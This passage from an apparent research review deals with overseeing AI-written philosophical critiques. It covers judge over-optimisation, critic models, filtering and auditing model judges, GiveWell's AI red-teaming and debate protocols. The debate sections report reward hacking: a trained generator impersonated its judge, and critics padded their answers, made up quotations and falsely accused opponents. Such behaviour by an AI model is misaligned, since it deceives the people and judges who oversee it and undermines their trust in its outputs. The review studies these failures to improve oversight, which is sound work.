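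They repeated the training with the general reward and gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. The error was less serious in the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

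Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that truncation is common in practice. The story experiments are still weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the generator can usually read the question, but they are better evidence about what happens when a generator can't do the task honestly. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

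Some positions may have no strong critique. A generator that must attack such a position can raise its score only by making a weak objection look strong. Developers could reduce this incentive by letting the generator answer that it has found no serious objection, and by rewarding that answer when experts agree.

### Fresh expert feedback between rounds

Because a generator changes during training, it starts to produce outputs that the judge has never seen experts rate. A natural remedy is to stop at intervals, have experts judge the new outputs, and update the judge. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by extending their curve. If *k* rounds of reinforcement learning each cover an equal part of the distance *d*, the gain increases by

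> β*d* ln *k*

So each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same 0.69β*d*. The estimate assumes α and β are the same in every round, and it must fail once the rounds become too short.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested the idea on two tasks without checkable answers. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for proposed research on AI safety. Stronger Claude models took the place of the human experts, and the proxy judge started as a copy of the generator. Ye and Benton measured success as a percentage of the improvement achieved by training directly on the expert's scores.

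| Judge used in training | Stories | Research plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted judge, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| New rubric each round | 35%, 50 times fewer expert ratings | 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned each round, less data | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned each round, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the judge's instructions helped with stories but not with research plans, while retraining the judge worked for both. When the researchers wrote new prompts for the judge, choosing the outputs on which the judge and the expert disagreed most worked no better than choosing outputs at random.

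When the judge for the story task learned only from the expert's scores, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps in every round. A judge that learned from the expert's written reasoning avoided this for much longer, even when the expert gave no score. A plausible explanation is that a score of 40 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was bad, so the judge has to guess, and the generator can exploit the wrong guesses.

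The results come from only one or two training runs per method. Real experts may also be harder to imitate than a model, and they are slower. Even the smallest versions with a fine-tuned judge used 3,000 expert ratings at the start, a batch larger than all of LMCA, and 1,500 more in each round. At ten minutes per critique, real experts would need 500 hours for the first batch and 250 hours for each round, not counting the time to write down their reasons.

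### Training a critic to find the worst flaw

Another way to save expert time is to check only the part of an output that is most likely to be wrong. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, called a critic, alongside the generator to find that part. When the generator writes a biography, the critic picks one claim that it predicts is false, and an external checker compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0, and the rewards are reversed if it is true.

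A biography is fully accurate only if its least reliable claim is true, so if a perfect critic picked out that claim, no other claim would need checking. The generator also can't rely on one type of mistake for long, because the critic learns to look for it.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on biographies of eight sentences. Accuracy is the average share of claims that are true.

| Training method | Accuracy | True claims | False claims | Checks used in training |
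| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.653 | 22.51 | 11.97 | |
| Reward model | 0.723 | 23.31 | 8.92 | |
| Checking every claim | 0.867 | 25.10 | 3.84 | 438,949 |
| Critic | 0.889 | 24.33 | 3.03 | 76,800 |

Training with the critic took 5.7 times fewer checks than verifying every claim and gave slightly higher accuracy, though the biographies contained slightly fewer true claims. Training against the reward model was less reliable. On four-sentence biographies, it reduced the same generator's accuracy from 0.696 to 0.654. Wu and colleagues also report the best average scores for code generation, where a checker can run the test the critic proposes.

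For philosophical critiques, the critic would write rebuttals, but there is no source like Wikipedia to check them against. An expert could judge whether a rebuttal succeeds, which would be easier than rating a whole critique because the rebuttal points to one supposed mistake. If a model does the checking instead, over-optimisation can return, because the critic would learn to write rebuttals that the model scores highly whether or not they succeed.

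Some flaws are easier to check, such as misquoting the position or attributing to it a premise it doesn't contain. Developers could also plant flaws themselves, as the CriticGPT researchers did with bugs. But training a generator only on such checks would teach it to avoid these flaws, and that wouldn't teach it to write a deep objection.

### Several judges

Using several judges reduces the errors they don't share. Suppose five judges each have a correlation of 0.7 with quality, and their errors are independent. Averaging their scores raises the correlation to 0.91, and the expected quality of the highest-scoring critique out of a hundred rises from 1.76 to 2.28. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging raises the correlation with quality to only 0.78 and the expected quality to 1.97. Even with an unlimited number of such judges, the correlation with quality would reach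 only 0.81.

Averaging protects less well against rare large errors, because one score that is far too high can still lift a bad critique above the others. Taking the lowest score is safer. If each of three judges overrates one critique in a hundred, and their errors are independent, all three will overrate only one critique in a million. The drawback is that an excellent critique can get a low score because a single judge fails to understand it.

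None of this helps with an error that every judge makes. The invented theorem would still win if they all accepted it. Gao and colleagues note that reward models' errors may well be related, and models that judged debate arguments agreed with each other more than with people. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier experiments found that ensembles (groups of reward models used together) can reduce over-optimisation, but those experiments didn't involve philosophical critiques. Judges built from different base models and trained on different experts' ratings would probably share fewer errors than copies of one model.

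### Stopping early

The simplest defence is to optimise less. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty that grows with KL to keep the generator close to its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. With either method, the generator also misses any real improvement that further optimisation would have produced.

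Developers can't rely on the judge's score to decide when to stop training, because it usually keeps rising after quality has started to fall. For the runs in which they changed only the judge's prompt, Ye and Benton had the expert rate 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. Human experts would need about 17 hours to rate 100 critiques. Checking less often is risky because over-optimisation began at different points in different runs and was hard to reverse.

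Bad results are easier to undo with best-of-n selection, because it leaves the generator unchanged. If the highest-scoring of a thousand arguments turns out to be worthless, a reader can go back to the highest-scoring of the first twenty-five.

### The missing experiment

The evidence so far comes from general requests, stories, research plans, biographies, programs and reading questions. The research plans are the closest to conceptual arguments, but the expert in that work was a model. When *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* appeared in 2026, the researchers had not yet trained a generator against their LMCA judge, which they called the natural next step.

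One reason to share their expectation that a generator would exploit the LMCA judge's weaknesses is that the judge learned from experts' scores alone and gives its rating without any reasoning. In the story experiment, the judge that learned from scores alone was the one that broke down within 200 steps. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two judges differ in some ways. For example, the LMCA judge spreads its prediction over ten digits. The LMCA judge also handled reworded critiques well, but nobody had written those critiques to fool it.

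A direct test would take only about 42 hours of expert time. The researchers could train a generator against the judge, save five versions along the way, and have each write 50 critiques of new positions. Experts would then rate all 250 in random order, spending ten minutes on each, without knowing which version wrote it. If the experts' ratings started to fall while the judge's kept rising, the point where they diverged would show how far anyone can safely optimise against this judge. The critiques on which the judge and experts differed most would also be the most useful for retraining the judge, provided the experts wrote down what was wrong with them.

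## When there are more arguments than experts can read

Suppose a generator has written 10,000 critiques of one essay, and an expert could judge any of them correctly in ten minutes. Judging them all would take her 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, and getting a second opinion on every critique would double that. If she can spare one forty-hour week, she can rate 240 critiques, or 2.4% of them. A model has to judge the rest, so she must decide which 240 ratings will help most.

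### Why a good filter returns mostly bad critiques

The obvious plan is to have the model judge rate every critique and the expert read only those that score above a cut-off. Suppose the expert would find 2% of the critiques worth answering, and the judge passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Rejected | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
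| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 critiques that passed the filter are good, or about 16%. Even so, the expert now finds a good critique about once an hour, compared with once every eight hours if she read the pool at random. But reading everything that passed would take 193 hours, and she has 40.

If *p* is the share of good critiques in the pool, *h* the share of good ones that the judge passes and *f* the share of bad ones that it passes, then

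> share of passed critiques that are good = *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Bad critiques are 49 times as common as good ones here, so *f* matters most. Raising *h* from 90% to 100% lifts the result only to 17%, while cutting *f* from 10% to 5% lifts it to 27%. To reach 50%, the judge would have to reject 98% of the bad critiques.

The result also depends on the generator. If 20% of its critiques were good, 69% of those the same judge returned would be good. A judge tested on a collection with many good critiques will therefore look more selective than it is on raw output.

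A second judge can screen the critiques the first one passed. If it has the same pass rates and makes independent errors, 162 good and 98 bad critiques remain, so 62% are good. But models may well share errors. If the second judge passes half of the bad critiques that the first one passed, and 95% of the good ones, only 26% of those left are good.

### What the filter throws away

An expert who reads only the critiques that passed will never see the 20 good ones that the judge rejected. Those 20 are probably not a random sample. A judge is most likely to miss an objection that is unfamiliar or that sounds like a concession, such as the critique about promises to the dead that begins by granting both premises. The expert may need these objections more than the familiar ones, which she could have thought of herself.

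To learn how many of the rejected critiques are good, she has to rate a random sample of them. Suppose she rates 60, which takes ten hours, and finds no good ones. If 5% of the rejected critiques were good, the probability of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so she can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if she finds no good critiques in a sample of *n*, the 95% upper limit on their share is 3/*n*.

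But five per cent of the 8,840 rejected critiques would be 442, more than twice the number of good critiques that passed. So the filter could have thrown away 70% of the good critiques even though she found none in her sample of 60. To show that it threw away fewer than 100, she would have to rate about 260 rejected critiques without finding a good one, which would take more than her whole week.

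She can do better by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where most of the good critiques that the judge rejected probably lie. She might rate one in ten of the 840 highest-scoring rejects and one in a hundred of the other 8,000, for a total of 164 ratings. Each good critique she finds in the first group then stands for ten, and each one in the second for a hundred. If she finds two in the first group and none in the second, she estimates that the judge missed 20. Finding one in the second group as well would raise the estimate to 120, so the figure is rough. That critique would also be a useful example of something the judge cannot recognise.

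An audit of this kind covers one judge, one cut-off and one pool. If developers retrain the generator, the expert needs a fresh sample.

### Duplicates and quick readings

Rejecting a good critique does no harm if another critique making the same objection has passed. The 200 good critiques might contain only fifteen different objections, and the reader needs to see each only once. Grouping critiques by objection could save more time than improving the judge. If the 1,160 critiques that passed fall into 300 groups, reading only the highest-scoring critique in each takes 50 hours instead of 193.

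Critiques have to be grouped by their reasoning, not their wording. A program that merges similar texts could easily treat Critiques 1 and 3 of Aunt Dahlia's argument as duplicates and keep the wrong one. It is safer to have a model state in a sentence which claim each critique attacks and why, then group the critiques by those sentences. The expert should also keep the other members of each group, so that if an objection looks promising but is badly argued, she can search the group for a better version.

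Not every critique needs a full rating. Cooper and colleagues note that many imprecise critiques are clearly bad, and doubt that it is worth working out exactly how strong they are. A reader can often tell within a minute that a text misquotes the position, supports it or repeats something it already concedes. Telling Critique 1 from Critique 3 takes longer, so a quick reading should remove only the plain failures.

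With these two steps, the work fits into the week. Spending a minute on each of the 300 groups takes five hours. If 100 survive, full ratings take another 17 hours, and the expert can keep side-by-side comparisons for the top critiques whose ratings are close. She then has about 18 hours left, enough to rate 110 of the critiques that the filter rejected.

### Sending experts the disagreements

Another option is to have experts rate the critiques on which model judges disagree. If one judge gives a critique 0.2 and another gives it 0.9, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the expert's rating shows which. Cooper and colleagues hand-picked some of LMCA's critiques from such disagreements and others from those the judges rated highly. Looking for disagreements is a good way to find hard cases for testing and retraining judges, but the resulting sample gives a misleading picture of the whole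 pool.

Suppose two judges, A and B, give yes-or-no verdicts on 10,000 critiques. They agree on 9,000 and are both wrong on 360 of those. They disagree on the other 1,000, where A is wrong 450 times and B 550 times. A's true error rate is 8.1% and B's is 9.1%. In a sample of disagreements, however, A will be wrong about 45% of the time and B about 55%. These two rates must add up to 100% however good the judges are, because exactly one of them is wrong about each critique in the sample. A third judge with a true error rate of 15% might get only 30% of this sample wrong and look better than both.

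The sample also leaves out the 360 errors that A and B share, which are 44% of A's errors. Adding highly rated critiques, as the LMCA team did, brings in some bad critiques that every judge overrates. Finding good critiques that every judge rates low still requires a random sample.

Weighting can remove the bias if some of the expert's ratings go to critiques on which the judges agree. She could rate 60 random critiques from each group and weight the error rates by the size of the groups. On average this gives the right answer for A:

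> 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 45% = 8.1%

The calculation requires knowing how likely each critique was to enter the sample. When people pick critiques by hand, nobody knows those probabilities, so a judge's error on LMCA cannot be converted into its error on a generator's raw output. Comparisons between judges on LMCA are safer, though they may be unfair to the models that helped select the critiques.

### Correcting a model judge's average

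Some questions are about the pool as a whole, such as whether a new generator writes better critiques than the old one. For these an average is enough. The average of the model judge's ratings is precise but may be far off, because the judge may be too generous. The average of an expert's ratings of a small random sample has no such bias, but it depends on which critiques happened to be in the sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two:

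> estimate = *m* − (*m*ₛ − *e*ₛ)

Here *m* is the model's average rating of the critiques that the expert has not rated, and *m*ₛ and *e*ₛ are the model's and the expert's average ratings on the sample. The formula subtracts the bracketed term, which measures how much higher the model's ratings are than the expert's.

For example, an expert rates 100 random critiques out of 10,000 and gives them an average of 0.31. The model gives the same critiques an average of 0.44 and the other 9,900 an average of 0.42. The model rates the sample 0.13 too high on average, so the estimate for the pool is 0.42 − 0.13 = 0.29. This is slightly below the expert's average because the model rated her sample slightly higher than the rest.

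The 95% confidence interval is

> estimate ± 1.96 × √(*s*²/*n* + *t*²/*N*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between model and expert on the *n* sampled critiques, and *t* is the standard deviation of the model's ratings of the *N* others. If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.7, *s* is 0.194 and the interval is ±0.038. The expert's ratings alone would give ±0.049, and she would need 164 of them to match the combined estimate. The model has saved her about eleven hours.

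With a poor judge the method can backfire. In this example, if the correlation were below 0.5, the differences would vary more than the expert's ratings do, and she would be better off ignoring the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the model counts:

> estimate = *e*ₛ + λ(*m* − *m*ₛ)

With λ at 0 this is the expert's average, and with λ at 1 it is the original method. The best value here is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 0.296 ± 0.035. This makes the estimate from 100 ratings as precise as the expert's average would be with 194.

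*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule for comparing two systems. When the pool is large, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the ratings, but one of 0.3 saves only 9%.

They tested the approach on six collections of machine translations that people had already scored. When they used only the scores from one metric based on a language model, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting with human scores brought that figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone. The uncertainty was almost always greater when the systems translated different texts rather than the same ones, which suggests that two generators of critiques should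 attack the same positions. They did not test the method on arguments.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. The original method assumes that the critiques the expert rates come from the same distribution as the rest (there are extensions for some kinds of shift), so a sample of disagreements would give the wrong correction. The judge must also be independent of the ratings. If someone has adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores matched those 100 ratings, the judge will seem more accurate than it is on the other 9,900. The sample must also be large enough. In simulations with few human ratings by Gao, Sicilia and Shi, the standard test too often reported differences that did not exist, and they recommend a permutation test instead. The correction also moves the average towards the expert's opinion, including any prejudice she has.

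Subtracting 0.13 from every rating also leaves the critiques in the same order, and the expert still doesn't know which ones the model overrated.

### GiveWell's experiment

A practical case comes from GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (December 2025). GiveWell is a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, largely to health programmes in poor countries. To "red team" research is to search it deliberately for ways it could be wrong. Between May and September 2025, the organisation had language models do this for its work on six programmes:

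1. ChatGPT 5 Pro compiled an overview of the academic literature, 15 to 20 pages long.
2. A model read this overview together with GiveWell's own report and some internal documents. The prompt told it to write 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how much each would change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15.
3. Researchers who worked on the programme reviewed the list and picked out the critiques worth investigating.

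| Programme | Critiques | Worth investigating | New to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs for children | at least 15, from three runs | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

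GiveWell estimates that about 85% of the critiques were not useful, because they rested on misunderstandings or seemed unlikely to affect its conclusions. By December 2025 it had the informal impression that newer models had raised the useful share from 15% to around 30%, but it had not repeated the test. For each programme, staff spent about 15 minutes gathering the material and running the prompts, and about an hour reviewing the output. At that rate the six programmes took roughly seven and a half hours of staff time and produced 17 leads, six of them new.

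That seems worthwhile even though most of the critiques were useless. The shares are not comparable with LMCA's ratings, because a sound objection to a minor point counts as useless here. The reviewers were also judging criticism of their own team's work, which may have made them too quick to dismiss it. GiveWell told a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had not rigorously compared the method with spending the same time reading the literature.

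GiveWell reports in its forum post that AI "was not helpful for filtering its own results", and that asking whether the report already covered a point reduced repetition but did not end it. Someone should also sample the 5 to 15 candidates that the model dropped in each run.

Rejecting every critique that has a false citation could discard some that are worth investigating. The concern in one critique was that free chlorine dispensers might lead officials to put off building piped water systems. The cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi apparently never took place, but the researchers still find the concern plausible and plan to investigate it. Demanding many citations at the start made the critiques worse, so the researchers asked for sources only after they found a critique credible. This order also limits source checking to critiques that might matter.

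The method was most useful for programmes GiveWell had read the least about. It found unfamiliar studies on syphilis but rarely anything new on bed nets, one of the most thoroughly researched programmes. The models often criticised data that GiveWell does not use. They also estimated the effect of their objections, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, without a solid basis.

Eleven of the 17 leads were problems that the researchers already knew about but had left out of the models' material. A forum reader suggested that the models might have seen them elsewhere, and GiveWell replied that its public writing on those topics didn't include them either. Researchers could use known problems to test, with little work, what a generator misses, by listing the problems in advance, withholding them, and counting how many the model fails to raise.

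A developer outside GiveWell argued in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* that the design of GiveWell's red-teaming was at fault. His system gives each part of the work to a separate model, including one that checks every citation and one that calculates effects in GiveWell's spreadsheet. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 critiques passed the system's checks, and he compared this 90% with GiveWell's 15–30%. The two figures measure different things, because researchers judged the critiques in GiveWell's test and models judged them in his. A filter that lets nearly everything through would also produce a 90% pass rate, and he concedes that his filters may be too permissive.

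GiveWell replied to him that it had since built a system of several models that performed better than its first one, though it gave no figures. In a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell still described "more limited success" with AI critiques of its research than with a model it had trained to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations. A reviewer can usually confirm a spreadsheet error by redoing the calculation, but she has to do new research to confirm that better housing explains part of the fall in malaria that researchers attribute to bed nets.

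## When experts cannot assess the arguments unaided

Given enough time, a GiveWell researcher could find out whether better housing explains part of the fall in malaria. But experts can't assess some arguments correctly however long they have. For example, a model might write a forty-page critique of a theory of consciousness with a mistake that no philosopher would notice. More ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake, so most proposals give the expert help, usually another model that looks for it.

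### Checking a flaw can be easier than finding it

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a programming problem on which a critic helped a weaker model judge a solution. The task is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The program being judged ruled out only values of *s* below *n*. On its own, the judge went through the sample cases and accepted the program. In another run, a critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2*n* − 1. With three nodes, for example, the root's subtree has size 3 and the other two have size at least 1 each, so the sum is at least 5, but the program would accept a target of 3. The judge confirmed the error and rejected the program.

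A rebuttal can do the same for a judge of philosophical critiques. A reader inclined to accept Critique 1 of Aunt Dahlia's argument may never ask herself whether someone who denies all moral duties could accept Premise 1. If she reads that question in a rebuttal, she can answer it quickly.

But a generator will also write a rebuttal of Critique 3 on request, which leaves the judge with two texts she can't assess. Debate goes further by letting each side attack what the other says. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, each of those needs ten more, and each of those needs another ten. If the conclusion is false, an opponent who knows where the mistake is can point to a false claim at each level, and the judge has to check only one of the thousand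 claims at the bottom.

The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best strategy is to be honest. Otherwise, the judge only learns which side argues better.

### What the early experiments left open

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first tests of debate gave mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Debate helped the judge, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), also tested tasks on which the judge had all the information, and the benefits on those tasks were weak or absent.

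Debaters who have read a story hidden from the judge can help the judge just by quoting it. An expert who rates a critique already has the whole text and the position it attacks, so she needs help with the reasoning.

### A stronger critic and a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. Both then gave a second speech, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after seeing only the proposer's defence of its answer, a setup called *consultancy*.

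The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for "incorrect", for example, combines the share of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts that are right with the share of incorrect answers that it labels "incorrect". If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

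The table shows the gain from debate over one-sided advice. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Own checking, advice → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
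| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. The 14.0-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge then did better with one-sided advice.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and only if the judge then checks what the critic says. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did its own checking less often after hearing the critic. In one case, the critic correctly objected that the program failed for *n* = 0, the only input it got wrong. The judge drew up a table that wrongly credited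 the program with a special rule for *n* = 0, and dismissed the objection. Neither condition held in either pairing, so the study can't show how much each contributes.

Judges improved mostly by rejecting wrong answers, accepting 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them in the three successful pairings. When good critiques are rare, this is the most useful way for a judge to improve. A single objection was enough, since the second round of speeches made no measurable difference.

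However, judges who heard the critic ended up within 3 points of the critic's accuracy. They had adopted a better-informed opinion, and nobody had trained the critic to mislead them. The experiment shows that an honest second opinion can help a weak judge who checks it, but it doesn't test whether debate protects the judge from a dishonest one.

When the judges are the best experts available, it is also hard to tell whether a critic is better than they are, because their own ratings are the only standard for comparison.

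### Debaters trained to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained both sides. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its answers. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training.

When the model had no opponent, it learned to manipulate the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. When the same model also learned to play the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without an opponent.

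But critics learned to manipulate the judge too. With no limit on length, they won almost every time by writing a lot. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, though Kenton and colleagues point out that such limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. That would be a serious problem in philosophy, where 150 words may not be enough to say what is wrong with an argument.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Critics then made up quotations and falsely claimed that the other side had misread the question. A reply from the first debater restored much of the lost accuracy. Further speeches seem more useful against a critic that has learned to bluff than against Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics.

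In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to train a critic. It quickly learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but was slow to learn how to convince the weaker judge of the truth, so these are different skills.

### Experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people without relevant expertise about unfamiliar topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

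Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after one-sided advice. One-sided advice is a weak baseline, however, because the adviser argued for the false statement half the time. People in the debate group got 38 of 92 answers right before debate and 53 after, and people who guessed would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The difference between the two groups' final accuracies could also be due to chance. Debate may have weakened people's false beliefs without doing much to establish true ones.

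Groups did better. A majority vote among people who had read the debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also informative, since judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the debates, after telling each copy to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. The only judge on a panel with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. This is some evidence against the assumption that lies are easier to refute than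 to defend. When the panels contained different models, the pattern reversed (18.7% and 25.8%), which is a reason to avoid panels of identical judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studies judges who start with strong opinions. It reports that people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time with the help of debate. Language models role-playing such people reached 78.5%.

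*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can still sway a judge when there is an opponent. In the experiment, 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, fallacies or an early framing of the case. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself.

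The study's design makes this a poor estimate of what happens in a real debate. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, which favours tricks that work. They also added the tricks without changing the opponent's speeches, so the opponent never exposed them, as a good opponent would. The result shows that people fall for rhetoric that goes unanswered.

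All of these experiments used questions with agreed answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions instead, and recorded the models' beliefs beforehand. If models argue better for what they already believe, a debate about ethics between two copies of one model will favour that model's existing view. The judge could easily mistake this advantage for evidence that the view is right.

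### When neither side can find the error

Even an honest and capable critic can fail if it knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates it with an example about prime numbers, a version of which follows.

Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She splits its possible divisors, from 2 up to its square root, into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor of the number. If all thousand claims are true, the number is prime.

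In fact, the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, so exactly one of the claims is false. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so he knows that Alice is wrong. But nobody knows a practical way to factor a number of this size, so he can't tell which claim is false, and Alice may not know either. If he picks one at random, he has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The judge sees a complete argument from Alice, and Bob can't point to a mistake in it.

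Philosophy has arguments like this. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. After enough steps, it follows that a million grains are not a heap. Everyone can see that the conclusion is false, but philosophers have argued since antiquity about where the reasoning fails.

In the heap paradox, the judge knows that the conclusion is absurd. If a model writes a 200-step critique of a plan for controlling advanced AI and concludes that the plan will fail, the judge doesn't know whether that conclusion is wrong. An opponent can reply that the critique must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say that about any argument. A judge who accepts this reply will reject good long arguments along with bad ones.

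### Protocols that don't require finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose *prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example, Bob can give each of Alice's thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. Together, these estimates allow for one false claim. The estimate for any true claim is too low by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing by attacking it. Only the estimate for the false claim is badly wrong, and she would reveal her own mistake by pointing to it.

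The protocol also makes it harder for honest debaters to win. If the number really were prime, Bob could give the same estimates, and Alice would again have no large error to point to. To win, she would need a *stable* argument, one that still works when the estimates for its supporting claims are slightly off. The protocol therefore assumes that true conclusions have stable arguments.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, that the earlier protocol guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and that Bob may need a different strategy for each dishonest strategy Alice could use. Their own protocol removes both limits but still assumes stability. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of its claims to examine further.

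They imagine that a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers are misreported or flawed. Checking one random paper from her list has about a one in four chance of exposing her, and checking ten has about a 95% chance. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one would overturn it. Checking ten at random would have only a 20% chance of finding it, so Bob can object that her argument is too fragile.

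When each supporting claim rests on further claims, Bob has to pick a false one at every level. The chance that he succeeds is at least

> 1 / ρ^*d*

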